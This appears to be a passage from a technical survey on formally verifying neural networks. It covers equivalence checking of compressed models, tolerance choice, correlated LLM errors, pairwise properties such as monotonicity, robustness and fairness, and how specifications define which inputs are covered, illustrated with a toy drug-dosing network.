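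The implication runs in one direction only. Suppose there are ten categories and the other nine all trail by exactly ln 9. Each rival's exponential is then one ninth of the winner's, the nine together equal it, and the winner's confidence is only 0.5. In general, the linear condition admits inputs with a confidence as low as

c / (c(2 − n) + n − 1)

for n categories. With two categories this equals c, so nothing is lost. With five and c = 0.9 it is about 0.69. The slack shrinks as c approaches 1, and with ten categories and c = 0.99 the lowest confidence is about 0.92. An earlier approximation used 35 line segments and had the same error at every threshold, at least 0.5 for ten categories.

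A proof under the linear condition remains valid because it covers every required input and some others. A counterexample may be spurious because the reference may be less than 90% confident at that input. The verifier has to compute the real softmax at that input before it reports a violation.

The lead also explains why following the difference doesn't help with plain same-answer claims, a result Teuber and colleagues had not expected. Suppose the verifier has shown that the copy's lead for some category is at most 0.5 below the reference's. A plain same-answer claim covers inputs where the reference's lead is barely above zero, so the copy's lead could be as low as −0.5, and the bound doesn't prove that the two models agree. With c = 0.9, the reference's lead is at least 2.2, so the copy's is at least 1.7 and the proof succeeds. Teuber and colleagues argue that this limit applies to differential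 verification in general, whatever shapes a tool uses for its bounds.

### Tests on compressed networks

Teuber and colleagues compared VeryDiff with general verifiers on three main groups of networks:

| Networks and claim | Queries | VeryDiff | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS aircraft networks, ε = 0.05 | 306 | 150 proved, 153 refuted | 121 proved, 150 refuted |
| Handwritten digits, ε = 1 | 701 | 352 proved, 62 refuted | 175 proved, 110 refuted |
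| Particle jets, same answer where confident | 1,600 | 77 proved, 1,427 refuted | 18 proved |

The appendices of the preprint *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) describe the design. For the aircraft networks, the copies had lost 5 to 30% of their units, and each query covered one of the regions that Katz and colleagues had used for their properties. The digit classifier had lost 5% of its units. Its queries let every pixel of an image change slightly or 15 to 24 chosen pixels change freely. Each tool had up to two minutes per query on one core of an ordinary four-core computer.

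On the digits, nearly all of VeryDiff's advantage comes from tracking the difference between the two models. Without this tracking, VeryDiff proved 23 claims instead of 352. For plain same-answer claims on the same family of networks, turning it off raised the number of proofs from 885 to 895. α,β-CROWN was still better at finding counterexamples for the digits, probably because it starts with a fast search for inputs that break the claim.

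The particle-jet networks are small classifiers for CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where a model has to sort collisions in real time on special hardware. Teuber and colleagues trained four of them, then made 40 smaller copies by removing 10 to 50% of their units and retraining briefly. They checked each copy on five ranges of inputs with eight confidence thresholds, allowing ten minutes per query. VeryDiff proved more than four times as many claims as α,β-CROWN. α,β-CROWN did as well on only three copies, and for those both tools proved agreement only at a confidence of 0.9999999, which may cover very few inputs. For the particle-jet networks, tracking the difference between the two models mainly saved time. Without this tracking, VeryDiff still proved 73 claims, though it took hundreds of times longer on some queries.

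The refutations show that equal accuracy is weak evidence of agreement. Pruning reduced the accuracy of 17 of the 40 copies to below 60%, compared with about 75% for the originals. But even if every query about those 17 failed, at least 747 of the 920 queries about the other 23 must have failed too, and those copies had an accuracy within about one and a half percentage points of their originals. Two classifiers that are each right 75% of the time can disagree on half of all inputs if they make their mistakes on different inputs.

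Teuber and colleagues report in their preprint that NeuroDiff, an earlier tool for ε-equivalence, checks only one output, usually the predicted category, while the standard definition limits the difference in every output. Its proofs and VeryDiff's therefore established different claims, and the team had to run a separate comparison on NeuroDiff's version. They also point out that none of the available equivalence tools comes with a sound argument about rounding, so the running programs may differ by slightly more than the proven tolerance.

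### Choosing the tolerance

A tolerance can be set from the largest error seen in training or from a strict requirement of the application, and *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec et al., 2025) mentions both options. A tolerance based on observed errors describes how closely the copy matches the original. It can't show that the match is close enough for the application, just as a dose limit taken from the model's own outputs can't show that the dose is safe.

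If the reference has a proven limit, the tolerance can be set from the margin between that limit and the point where harm begins. Since f never exceeds 3 ml, any copy within ε of it never exceeds 3 + ε. If harm begins above 3.2 ml, ε can be as large as 0.2 ml. Mathiesen and colleagues reason similarly about networks that approximate the equations of a physical system. They treat the approximation error as a disturbance that can shift the network's prediction by up to ε in either direction at every step. Proving that the network is safe under every such disturbance also proves that the original system is safe.

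The phrase "at every step" matters for a pump because errors can add up. If a patient's measurement stays at 2, the copy gives 0.1 ml too much each time, or 2.4 ml over 24 doses. If the extra drug also changes the next measurement, the two models receive different inputs, and a claim about their outputs on the same input no longer limits how much the treatments can differ.

A single tolerance may also not suit the whole input range. A difference of 0.1 ml is about 3% of a 3 ml dose but 100% of a 0.1 ml dose. Mathiesen and colleagues note that ε can vary by region or by output. For f and g, the claim could require exact agreement up to x = 1, a difference of at most 0.05 ml from there to 1.5, and at most 0.1 ml above that. This claim is true and much more informative than one with a single tolerance of 0.1 ml.

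Rounding sets a lower limit on useful tolerances. In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) consider a customer who pays a provider to run a public model and wants to know that the provider didn't substitute a cheaper one. Requiring identical outputs would reject honest providers, because rounding differences make the same network give slightly different results on different graphics processors, and sometimes on the same one. The TAO procedure allows a tolerance for each operation in the network, such as one matrix multiplication. When a customer and a provider disagree, it narrows the dispute to a single operation and checks that operation.

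Yao and colleagues tried two sources for these tolerances. The standard for floating-point arithmetic gives a worst-case bound on rounding error, which is certain but very loose. They also measured the differences for four models on four types of processor. For the transformer models, the measured tolerances were 100 to 1,000 times tighter. The researchers also played a dishonest provider who tries to hide a changed result within the permitted error. Up to 2.4% of attempts on the language model Qwen3-8B succeeded under the worst-case tolerances, and none did under the measured ones, which also produced no false alarms. The tolerance can be taken from observed behaviour without circularity because the question is whether the provider ran the agreed model, and measurements of honest runs are evidence about that. New types of hardware would need new measurements.

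Sometimes only one direction of disagreement is harmful. Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems*, give the example of a program that estimates how likely it is that a patient's hepatitis is absent, minor, moderate, major or extreme. They define four standards for a copy:

- *Justifiably trustworthy*: it gives every outcome the same probability as the original.
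- *Equally trustworthy*: it does so for the relevant outcomes, here moderate to extreme.
- *Weakly trustworthy*: it gives each relevant outcome at least the original's probability, and both programs treat the same outcomes as possible.
- *Almost trustworthy*: as above, but the copy may use a different set of outcomes, for instance without "minor".

A copy that slightly overestimates serious disease can be acceptable if doctors use it to decide who needs further tests. But the two weaker standards don't separately limit the overestimate. A copy that gives "absent" and "minor" a tiny probability for every patient can pass, although doctors relying on it would send everyone for tests. A tolerance in the other direction would exclude it.

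For the dosing model, the one-sided claim "the copy never gives less than the reference" is true of g, and "the copy never gives more" is false for every measurement above 1. If the danger is an overdose, all of g's errors are in the dangerous direction. The claim that they stay below 0.1 ml doesn't specify their direction.

### Copies of copies

Manufacturers often compress a model that is itself a compressed version of another. Even if each version is ε-equivalent to the one before, the last may not be ε-equivalent to the original. Suppose each new version of the dosing model moves the last weight by another 0.1, from −1 to −0.9, then to −0.8, and so on. Each version is within 0.1 ml of the one before, so every claim in the chain is true. But after ten steps the weight is zero and the model returns 2x. At x = 2 that is 4 ml, which is 1 ml more than the original returns. Manufacturers can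 prevent this by comparing each version with the original, or by adding up the tolerances and stopping before the sum exceeds the allowed limit.

Same-answer equivalence carries over as long as the claims cover the same inputs and no scores are tied, but confidence-based equivalence does not. Suppose the reference is 95% confident that a picture shows a dog, and the first copy agrees with only 60% confidence. If the second copy is tested against the first with c = 0.9, the claim doesn't cover this picture, so the second copy can answer "wolf" without violating it.

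One-sided standards hold along a single chain of copies, because if no copy gives less than the one before it, none gives less than the original. But Ceragioli and Primiero prove that two identical programs can each have an endless chain of almost trustworthy copies, such that the two chains never match again. In their construction, each copy in one chain moves half of the remaining probability of an irrelevant outcome to a relevant one, and each copy in the other chain moves a third. Two hospitals that started from the same program could therefore each approve every update correctly and end up giving patients different estimates.

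### Agreement as evidence of correctness

When a model agrees with a trusted reference, people can extend to it whatever confidence they already had in the reference. A different argument treats agreement between two models as evidence that both are right, even if nobody has checked either of them. This argument is appealing for language models because checking their answers takes people a lot of work. The strength of the evidence depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. A compressed copy shares almost all of its original's mistakes, so agreement between the two is very little evidence that either is correct.

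Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, put this into a formula. Suppose two models judge a set of false statements and wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of them. The share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁))·√(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the models accept 10% and 5% of the false statements and their errors are independent, both accept only 0.5%. At a correlation of 0.25, which is what Gorbett and colleagues measured for the text answers of language models, the figure is 2.1%. If the better model's errors are all among the other's, it is 5%, and the second model catches nothing that the first one missed.

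Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models of very different sizes, from five families, on five sets of statements. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, they found that up to 37% of the statements that both models in a pair accepted were false. Choosing models from different families helped less than people usually assume. The researchers also read the models' judgments from their internal activations, using small classifiers called probes. With one type of probe, pairs from different families had a correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 within a family, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This is because the first term of the formula depends only on how often each model is wrong. Choosing a more accurate second model may therefore help more than choosing a more different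 one.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that they often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. On multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right. High confidence does not rule out a shared error. In a small exploratory test on 46 hard science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found six questions that all four models got wrong, and the wrong answers shared by models from different companies were mostly confident ones.

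Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove that two models share some errors without knowing the right answers. They pair each statement with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". Exactly one of the two is true, so if both models accept both statements, they have made the same mistake. The share of pairs where this happens is a lower limit on the share of false statements that both models accept. Suppose that in 100 pairs, both models accept the false statement 10 times, and in 6 of those cases both also accept the true one. The contradictions then prove a rate of at least 6%. In the other 4 cases, at least one model rejects the true statement, so its two answers are consistent. A model that has learned to avoid contradictions makes nearly all of its mistakes this way, and finding them requires knowing which number is larger.

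## Claims that compare a model's answers to different inputs

Claims of agreement compare two models on the same input. A claim can also compare one model's answers to different inputs. Suppose a higher measurement means a sicker patient, and a third version of the dosing model is

h(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 1)

This version gives 2 ml at x = 1 and 1 ml at x = 2. It satisfies the range claim, since its dose stays between 0 and 3 ml for every measurement from 0 to 2. But the sicker patient gets half as much, and nobody can see this by looking at either dose alone.

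Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, use the term *hyperproperty* for a requirement that relates several runs of one network. With two runs, the general form is:

for all x and x′, P(x, x′) implies Q(x, x′, f(x), f(x′))

A counterexample is now a pair of inputs. Suppose a tester runs h once and gets 1 ml at x = 2. This run can't refute the claim that a sicker patient never gets a smaller dose, because a model that always returns 1 ml satisfies the claim and would give the same result. A monitor that looks at one dose at a time has the same limitation. To detect a violation, it would have to store earlier results or run the model again on a changed input.

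### Monotonicity, robustness and individual fairness

*Monotonicity* is the requirement that h breaks, that a worse reading never lowers the dose:

x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′)

The original model f is monotonic because both of its straight pieces rise, the first by 2 ml per unit of x and the second by 1 ml per unit. The compressed copy g is also monotonic.

If the model has several inputs, the claim must also hold the others fixed. Boetius and Leue's formula for monotonicity omits this condition. If a model also takes body weight, the formula applies in both directions to two patients with the same measurement but different weights. Each must get at least as much as the other, so both must get the same amount. Only a model whose output doesn't depend on weight can satisfy that, which is surely not what they meant.

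*Robustness* requires that small changes to the input have little or no effect. For a numerical output, with input radius r and tolerance ε:

|x − x′| ≤ r implies |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

Since f rises by at most 2 ml per unit, the doses it gives for two readings at most r apart differ by at most 2r ml. If repeated readings of the same patient differ by up to 0.05, the doses differ by at most 0.1 ml. When a model takes several inputs, the distance between x and x′ is usually the largest difference in any single input. For a classifier, the postcondition is that it gives x and x′ the same answer.

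*Individual fairness* requires that changing only a protected attribute, such as gender or ethnicity, does not change the answer:

x and x′ differ only in the protected attribute implies f(x) and f(x′) are the same answer

*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) checked this for two small networks, covering only people for whom the network's confidence was above a threshold. One network rated people's credit risk as good or bad. Changing gender or age never changed a rating made with more than 50% confidence, and each proof took about 10 seconds. The researchers also found pairs of similar people whom the network rated differently, so it was not giving everyone the same rating. The other network predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Changing only a defendant's ethnicity could reverse a prediction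 made with more than 99% confidence. Raising the threshold to 99.9% made the claim provable, and the proof took nearly three hours.

Boetius and Leue call this claim overly simplistic because a developer can satisfy it simply by withholding the attribute from the model. Other inputs, such as a postcode, may still reveal the attribute. The claim can also be unsuitable for the task. Age may be irrelevant to a credit rating, but a model that sets drug doses without using age could harm an infant.

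### Checking pairs of inputs

As with two models, an ordinary verifier can check a claim about pairs if someone builds a single larger network. To check the monotonicity of f, Boetius and Leue's method would use three parts:

1. The first part takes any two numbers u and v from 0 to 2 and passes on the smaller as x and the larger as x′. Ordinary layers can do this, since max(u, v) = ReLU(u − v) + v.
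2. Two copies of f compute f(x) and f(x′).
3. The last part computes f(x′) − f(x).

The verifier then has to prove that the larger network's output is never below zero. Boetius and Leue left tests of the method on real networks for later work.

Bounds on the difference between the two runs can be too loose, as they can for two models. One example is the claim that readings within 0.05 of each other give doses within 0.1 ml. Each inner unit of f can differ by at most 0.05 between the runs. Plain intervals then allow a dose difference of 2 × 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.15 ml, which is too loose to prove the claim. That worst case can't happen, because it needs one unit to rise while the other falls, and both rise or stay level when the input rises. If the verifier treats x ≥ x′ and x ≤ x′ as separate cases, the limit drops to 0.1 ml.

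Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, built a verifier called SABRE that splits a problem according to which of the two runs gives an inner unit the larger value. Earlier tools split on whether a unit's own input was positive or negative. On 817 problems, SABRE solved more than the methods they compared it with, and was faster. It can't settle every problem, and some of the violations it reports may be false alarms.

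### Several meanings of "robust"

"The model is robust" can refer to several different claims. Cordeiro and colleagues define robustness as a limit on how far the outputs move, but, as with the dog and the wolf, a classifier's answer can change when its scores have hardly moved. Afzal, Akshay and Gupta (2025), in *Verifying rich robustness properties for neural networks*, compare versions that also take confidence into account. Each one concerns a given image and all altered images within r of it:

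| Version | Requirement for every altered image |
|---|---|
| Standard | The answer is the same as for the original |
| Relaxed | The answer is the same, or its confidence is below c |
| Strong | If the original's confidence is at least c₁, the answer is the same and its confidence is above c₂ |
| Smooth | Confidence in the original answer changes by less than a set amount |

Afzal and colleagues illustrate these with small photographs in ten categories, letting each colour value shift by up to 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. One network labelled a photograph "horse" with 86% confidence and an altered copy "deer" with 24%. For this photograph, it fails the standard version but passes the relaxed version with c = 80%, because no altered copy gets a wrong answer with that much confidence. The same network labelled another photograph "ship" with 96% confidence and an altered copy "ship" with 22%.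 For this photograph, it passes the standard and relaxed versions but fails the strong version with c₂ = 30%.

A second network was 51% confident that a photograph showed a truck. Small changes to the photograph could raise this to 97% or lower it to 4%. The rise alone breaks smoothness, although the network's answer is still "truck". At 4%, "truck" can't be the top answer among ten categories, so the network also fails the standard version.

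The standard version implies the relaxed one. The strong version implies the standard one only if the original's confidence reaches c₁, and otherwise it is vacuously true. Afzal and colleagues first set c₁ at 57.5%, roughly the average confidence over all their original images. None of their handwritten digits reached that level, so every digit query passed without providing any evidence of robustness. They then lowered c₁ to 22% for the digits, and with c₂ at 17% or 20%, every non-vacuous query had a counterexample.

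For three traffic-sign networks, the verifier refuted 42 of 45 queries and left 3 undecided at every confidence threshold, even 98%. One network was 100% confident that a sign showed a speed limit of 80 km/h, and 99.99% confident that a slightly altered version showed 120 km/h. A car that alerts its driver only to low-confidence answers would not flag either one.

### Extra layers for complicated postconditions

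To refute the relaxed version, a verifier must find an altered image for which a wrong category's score leads all the others by a large enough margin (Afzal and colleagues also replace the softmax condition with a lead in the scores). This condition combines many "and"s and "or"s: category 1 leads category 2 and category 3 and so on, or category 2 leads category 1 and category 3 and so on. Most verifiers work best with only one of the two connectives, and adapting each verifier to each new claim would be slow and error-prone. Afzal and colleagues instead add layers to the end of the network so that the verifier has to check only one number.

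The dose claim 0 ≤ y ≤ 3 shows the basic step. It consists of two conditions, and a small extra layer can compute

s = ReLU(−y) + ReLU(y − 3)

Each term is zero if its condition holds and positive if it doesn't, so s is zero exactly when both conditions hold. For g at x = 2, s is 0.1. A similar sum expresses "or", because a sum of ReLU outputs is positive exactly when at least one of them is.

Combining "and" with "or" takes more care, because zero means "true" for the "and" sum and "false" for the "or" sum. A layer between them subtracts the first result from a small constant, which turns zero into a positive number. A ReLU then ensures that any first result above the constant becomes zero. The verifier checks whether the final number is below a threshold η, which amounts to checking the sign of their difference.

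Results just above zero are ambiguous, because the subtraction leaves them positive too. A reported counterexample can therefore fail a condition by up to 2η, but proofs remain valid. Afzal and colleagues set η to 0.0001. Boetius and Leue's method avoids the ambiguity by using a minimum for "and" and a maximum for "or", both of which network layers can compute exactly.

Afzal and colleagues report tests on 8,870 benchmarks. The networks range from one with 512 ReLU units to an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The four datasets contain only 458 combinations of a network and a query, so most of the 8,870 benchmarks repeat a combination with another version or threshold. On the largest network, α,β-CROWN left 11 of 18 queries undecided at every threshold.

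For the digits and photographs, the verifier proved the standard version in 72% of cases, refuted it in 16% and left 13% undecided. They also tried a weaker version, which holds if either the top answer or the set of top two answers stays the same. Every proof of the standard version also proves the weaker one, yet the verifier proved the weaker one in only 58% of cases and left 32% undecided. Because a weaker claim can be harder to check, it makes sense to try the standard version first.

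Afzal and colleagues tested whether the extra layers help by using Marabou, which also accepts complicated conditions directly. Marabou ran out of memory on many of the photograph queries, so the comparison covers only the digit networks, the largest of which has 1,536 ReLU units. Marabou timed out less often with the extra layers than with the direct encoding. α,β-CROWN with the extra layers did even better, but that result reflects the strength of the tool as well as the method.

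### From one image to all inputs

The versions in the table are *local* claims, because one of the two inputs is a fixed image. The network's answer for that image is known in advance, so a local claim is an ordinary claim about one run, and a single altered image can refute it. In a *global* claim, both inputs can vary over the whole input space, so refuting it requires a pair of inputs.

The plain global claim, that any two inputs within r of each other get the same answer, is false for almost every useful classifier. Suppose a classifier labels one picture "dog" and another "wolf". If someone changes the first into the second in steps no larger than r, the label has to change at some step, and the pictures just before and after that step are a counterexample. This happens however small r is, even if the classifier is right about every picture. The claim can be true only if the classifier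 gives every input the same answer, or if the inputs fall into separate groups more than r apart, as yes-or-no inputs can. Numerical outputs don't have this problem because they can change gradually, as f's dose does.

In 2024, Athavale and colleagues solved the problem by adding confidence to the precondition:

x and x′ within r of each other and confidence at x > c together imply the same answer at x and x′

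The classifier may change its answer where it is unsure, but every input it classifies confidently must be more than a distance r from the nearest input that gets a different answer. For the credit network, this claim was disproved by counterexamples at confidence thresholds below 0.7 and proved at thresholds above 0.75.

This can still be too strict. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) describes a picture that a network labels "dog" with 95% confidence and, after a small change, "cat" with 60%. The paper proposes a *symmetric* claim, which covers a pair only if the network is confident about both inputs. With a confidence threshold of c = 80%, this pair is no longer a counterexample. Excluding it is reasonable if the system rejects answers below 80% or passes them to a person, but not if the system acts on every answer.

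A two-category classifier that gives an input x the scores x and 0 shows the difference between the two claims. Its answer changes at x = 0, and its confidence reaches 75% at a distance of ln 3, or about 1.1, on either side. With r = 1.5, the inputs 1.1 and −0.4 refute the 2024 claim. The symmetric claim is true because confident inputs with different answers are at least 2 ln 3, or about 2.2, apart.

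According to the 2026 paper, the 2024 method had handled networks with at most 15 ReLU units. The 2026 paper's tool, TwoSafe, handled a network with 500, which recognises a person's activity from 561 sensor values. TwoSafe proved the symmetric claim for this network in 11 seconds, with c = 90% and changes of up to 1/200 of each sensor's range. It couldn't decide the 2024 version of the claim.

Athavale and colleagues tried to rule out vacuous proofs by looking for inputs that reach the confidence threshold. They found such inputs for every network except the one for aircraft collision avoidance. The proofs for that network, some of which took almost two hours, may therefore give no information about its behaviour.

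### When the answer should change

A model that always returns 1.5 ml is robust, monotonic and fair. Claims about pairs of inputs can exclude such models by also requiring a minimum response, for example that increasing the measurement by 0.5 raises the dose by at least 0.5 ml. The dosing model f satisfies this because its dose rises by at least 1 ml per unit of measurement.

A model can give almost the same answer to every input without anyone noticing. In 2024, Athavale and colleagues reported that a network predicting whether law students pass the bar exam was robust at confidence values above 0.5. The network has only two possible answers, so its confidence is never below 0.5. If the claim also holds at 0.5, the step-by-step argument applies again, and no change in a student's grades or test scores alone can change the prediction. The network's 94% accuracy doesn't rule this out, because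 if 94% of the students pass, a model that always answers "pass" is just as accurate.

Robustness around a single image doesn't show that the network's answer is correct. The standard robustness claim compares the network's answers for the altered images with its answer for the original, so a network that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign can satisfy the claim by making the same mistake on every altered image.

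Some small changes in the input should change the answer. Suppose a hospital wants an alarm for every measurement above 1.9 and none at or below it. Measurements of 1.899 and 1.901 must get different answers, so no model can follow this rule and also satisfy the plain global claim with r = 0.01. The hospital could let the model answer "measure again" between 1.89 and 1.91, and require two nearby measurements to get the same answer only when neither answer is "measure again". Boetius and Leue give a formula of this kind, with an extra category for inputs where the classifier is not robust.

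## Which inputs a claim covers, and how many of them must pass

Local claims cover a photograph and its near copies, and global claims cover every possible grid of pixels, nearly all of which look like television static. People care about the inputs the model will receive in use, and neither kind of claim matches that set. Researchers often call it the *data manifold*. Cordeiro and colleagues see no reason to require any particular behaviour outside it, but they note that it usually has no precise mathematical definition. An interval such as 0 ≤ x ≤ 2 can define the valid inputs for a single measurement, but nobody has a comparable condition for photographs.

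### Regions around known examples

In most claims about image networks, the precondition covers a small region around each training image. This region usually contains every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than the input radius r.

Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, call this approach "data as specification" and argue that it covers far too little. They measured the distances between images of the same digit in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. For every digit, even the two closest images were clearly further apart than 0.05, the largest radius in the 2021 verification competition. A region of that radius around one image therefore contains no other image of the same digit from the collection. Even similar images can be this far apart because drawing a pen stroke slightly further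 to the left turns some pixels from black to white, the largest difference a pixel can have.

Enlarging the regions around training images to cover new images can make a claim false. Geng and colleagues took a test image of a 1 and found the closest training image. The network classified an altered copy of that training image, at a distance of 0.2 from the original, as an 8. The test image was further from the training image than this copy, so any region large enough to include it would also include a counterexample. By their count, regions around the training images covered 0% of the test images. Such regions are still useful for claims about an attacker who makes small changes to known images, but even a proof for every training image gives no guarantee about new handwritten digits.

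### Conditions on the inner units

Geng and colleagues propose describing the covered inputs by which units in the network are on or off. A ReLU unit is "on" if its output is positive and "off" if its output is zero. An *activation pattern* lists some units that must be on and others that must be off. In the dosing model f, the pattern "the second unit is off" selects measurements up to 1. It is true that f gives at most 2 ml for every input with this pattern. In a large network, a pattern can select a big, irregular region of inputs that nobody could describe in terms of pixels.

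A pattern for the digit 1 comes from running a network with four layers of 256 units on the training images of a 1. The pattern consists of the units that were on for at least 99% of these images and the units that were off for at least 99%. The verifier Marabou proved that the network answers 1 for every possible input with this pattern. Of the 1,135 test images of a 1, 959 (84%) have the pattern.

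The result depends on the 99% threshold. If a unit has to behave the same way for all the training images, fewer units qualify and the pattern is looser. It then fits 99% of the test images of a 1, but also eight images of other digits. At this setting, Geng and colleagues could construct inputs that fit the patterns of any two digits at once, so the claims for the two digits can't both be true. At 90%, the pattern is so strict that it fits only 11% of the test images of a 1. The digit 1 is also the most favourable case. For all ten digits together, the patterns at the 99% threshold fit 7,815 of the 10,000 test images, and 24 images fit the pattern of a digit other than their label.

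Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, made the patterns cover more by dropping every unit the proof doesn't need. Their example is the region of "weak left" advice in one head-on encounter from ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system. Regions around three data points covered 4.23% of it, and a pattern common to the same three points covered 10.61%. A pattern learned from the whole region covered 26.36%, and dropping the unnecessary units raised this to 32.43%. For VGG-19, a large image network, a proof was impractical, so they could only estimate which units matter.

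Checking whether an image has an activation pattern requires running the network on it, which already reveals the network's answer. A proof about the pattern adds only that no input with a different answer shares it, but this makes the pattern useful as a monitor. If the network answers 1 and the pattern for 1 is absent, the image is unlike most of the training images of a 1, so a person might look at it.

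### Specifications that record a model's faults

A more serious objection is that a specification inferred from a model may include the model's mistakes. For example, the faulty dosing model h gives sicker patients less. It gives 3 − x ml above x = 1, so a tool that analyzed h would find that the dose is below 2 ml whenever the second unit is on. A verifier can prove that h has this property, but as a specification it would rule out the sound model f, which gives every patient with x above 1 more than 2 ml.

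Geng and colleagues show a test image labeled 7 that a verified pattern identifies as a 1. They blame the label because the image also looks like a 1 to people. They may be right, but a verifier would have produced the same proof if the network had been wrong.

*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) aimed to extract descriptions of a network's behaviour that can "act as formal specifications for the network". *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a successor tool, which runs a network on a set of data, records the activity of one inner layer and trains a decision tree to predict the output from it. Each path through the tree that leads to a single outcome becomes a rule, which the tool tests on other data and passes to Marabou for a proof. The user can look for rules that predict the network's answer, right or wrong, or only its correct answers. However,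 the labels in the data are the only source of information about correctness. In the digit example, Marabou proves only that the network answers 5, because the network's weights contain no information about whether an image really shows a 5.

One rule for the digit 5 applied to 78% of the test images that the network correctly classified as a 5, and Marabou proved it in 15 seconds. The proof covers only a box around the training images that fit the rule. If a proof fails, the tool narrows the precondition. It first fixes the inner layer to the values from one training image, and if that isn't enough, it fixes the input as well. The claim then covers a single image whose answer is already known, so the proof is certain to succeed. A reader who sees that a rule was "proved" therefore needs to know how far the precondition was narrowed.

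Inferred rules can also be coincidences. Gopinath and colleagues looked for rules that predict when CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, correctly tells cars from trucks. From 263,168 activation values per image, their tool produced one rule for correct answers and one for wrong answers, both without exceptions in the training data. On test images, the rule for correct answers held 67% of the time and the rule for wrong answers 36%. The reported percentages imply that CLIP got 100 of the 149 test images right, which is also 67%, so the first rule had no predictive value and the second did little better than chance.

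Inferring the specification from something other than the model is safer. Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems*, mention that Pensieve, a network that chooses the quality of streamed video, systematically avoided two of the available bit rates. Rules inferred from its behaviour would have turned this fault into a requirement. Their tool, SpecTRA, learns from the older, hand-written algorithms that such networks replace. It keeps the situations in which these algorithms leave at least one option unused and groups similar ones into boxes. In each box, the network must choose an option that at least one of the algorithms chose there.

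Using several algorithms makes the specification less likely to copy the faults of any one of them, though a fault they all share would remain. The boxes also contain situations nobody observed, so some of the requirements are guesses. Chaudhary and colleagues describe the result as guidance, partly because a good network should sometimes do better than the old algorithms.

A second network can also define the covered inputs by generating realistic images of the conditions the model may encounter. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) acknowledges that the guarantee is only as good as the generating network. If that network never produces images of snow, the guarantee doesn't cover snow.

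### Quantities in the world and numbers in the network

Even when people agree on which patients a claim should cover, they have to translate the precondition into the network's input values. Suppose the dosing network takes a normalised value z = (x − 1)/0.5 instead of the measurement x. The range 0 ≤ x ≤ 2 then becomes −2 ≤ z ≤ 2. An engineer who forgets the conversion and gives the verifier 0 ≤ z ≤ 2 gets a valid proof that covers only patients with measurements from 1 to 2.

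Cordeiro and colleagues call this mismatch the *embedding gap*. In *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*, Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey distinguish between *user variables*, which appear in the claim as a person would write it, and *network variables*, the network's own inputs and outputs. The standard query format for verifiers accepts only network variables, so someone has to express the user variables in terms of them. In their example, a network takes as inputs the sum and the difference of two quantities, a₀ + a₁ and a₀ − a₁. The condition "a₀ is positive" then becomes "half the total of the two network inputs is positive". Even a small image network has 784 inputs, too many to convert by hand. Most specification languages restrict how users may transform the inputs, which Daggitt and colleagues note generally prevents people from stating claims in meaningful,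 unnormalised units.

Yes-or-no questions cause a different problem. Suppose the network has a second input k for impaired kidney function, with 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes". A verifier can check the two answers separately, but 20 such questions would give 1,048,576 combinations. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the most common solution is to have the verifier check every value from 0 to 1, including values like 0.97 that have no meaning.

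A proof over the whole interval is valid because the interval includes 0 and 1, but a refutation may rely on a value in between that no patient can have. For example, a network might add k − ReLU(2k − 1) ml to the dose that f gives. This term is zero for both real answers, so the dose never exceeds 3 ml for any patient. At k = 0.5 the term is 0.5, and the verifier will report a dose of 3.5 ml for a patient whose answer is halfway between yes and no. An engineer has to discard this counterexample, which leaves the claim undecided until someone checks the two cases separately. If k were instead a probability output by another model, values in between would be real inputs and the counterexample would be valid.

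### Requiring a share of the inputs to pass

A claim about all covered inputs is false if a single one fails. Two compressed models may both break such a claim, one on 0.5% of inputs and the other on 10%, and the verdict doesn't distinguish them. *SimCert* therefore relaxes ε-equivalence, the requirement that two models never differ by more than ε. It requires agreement on at least a *pass proportion* γ of the inputs:

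size of {x : P(x) and |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε} ≥ γ · size of {x : P(x)}

"Size" means length for one input, area for two and volume for more. The dosing model f and its compressed copy g differ by at most 0.05 ml for measurements up to 1.5, which is three quarters of the range from 0 to 2. The claim with ε = 0.05 is therefore true for γ = 0.75 and false for γ = 0.9. This definition counts every measurement equally. If most patients on a ward had measurements near 2, the models would differ by more than 0.05 ml for most of them, but the claim with γ = 0.75 would still be true.

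To prove such a claim, SimCert finds two linear functions of the input that the difference between the models always lies between. It then uses Bernstein's inequality, a result from probability theory, to limit how often these functions can leave the tolerance. An earlier tool, PROVEN, used Hoeffding's inequality, which depends only on how widely a quantity can range. Bernstein's inequality also takes the variance into account, which helps because the difference between a network and its compressed copy tends to vary little.

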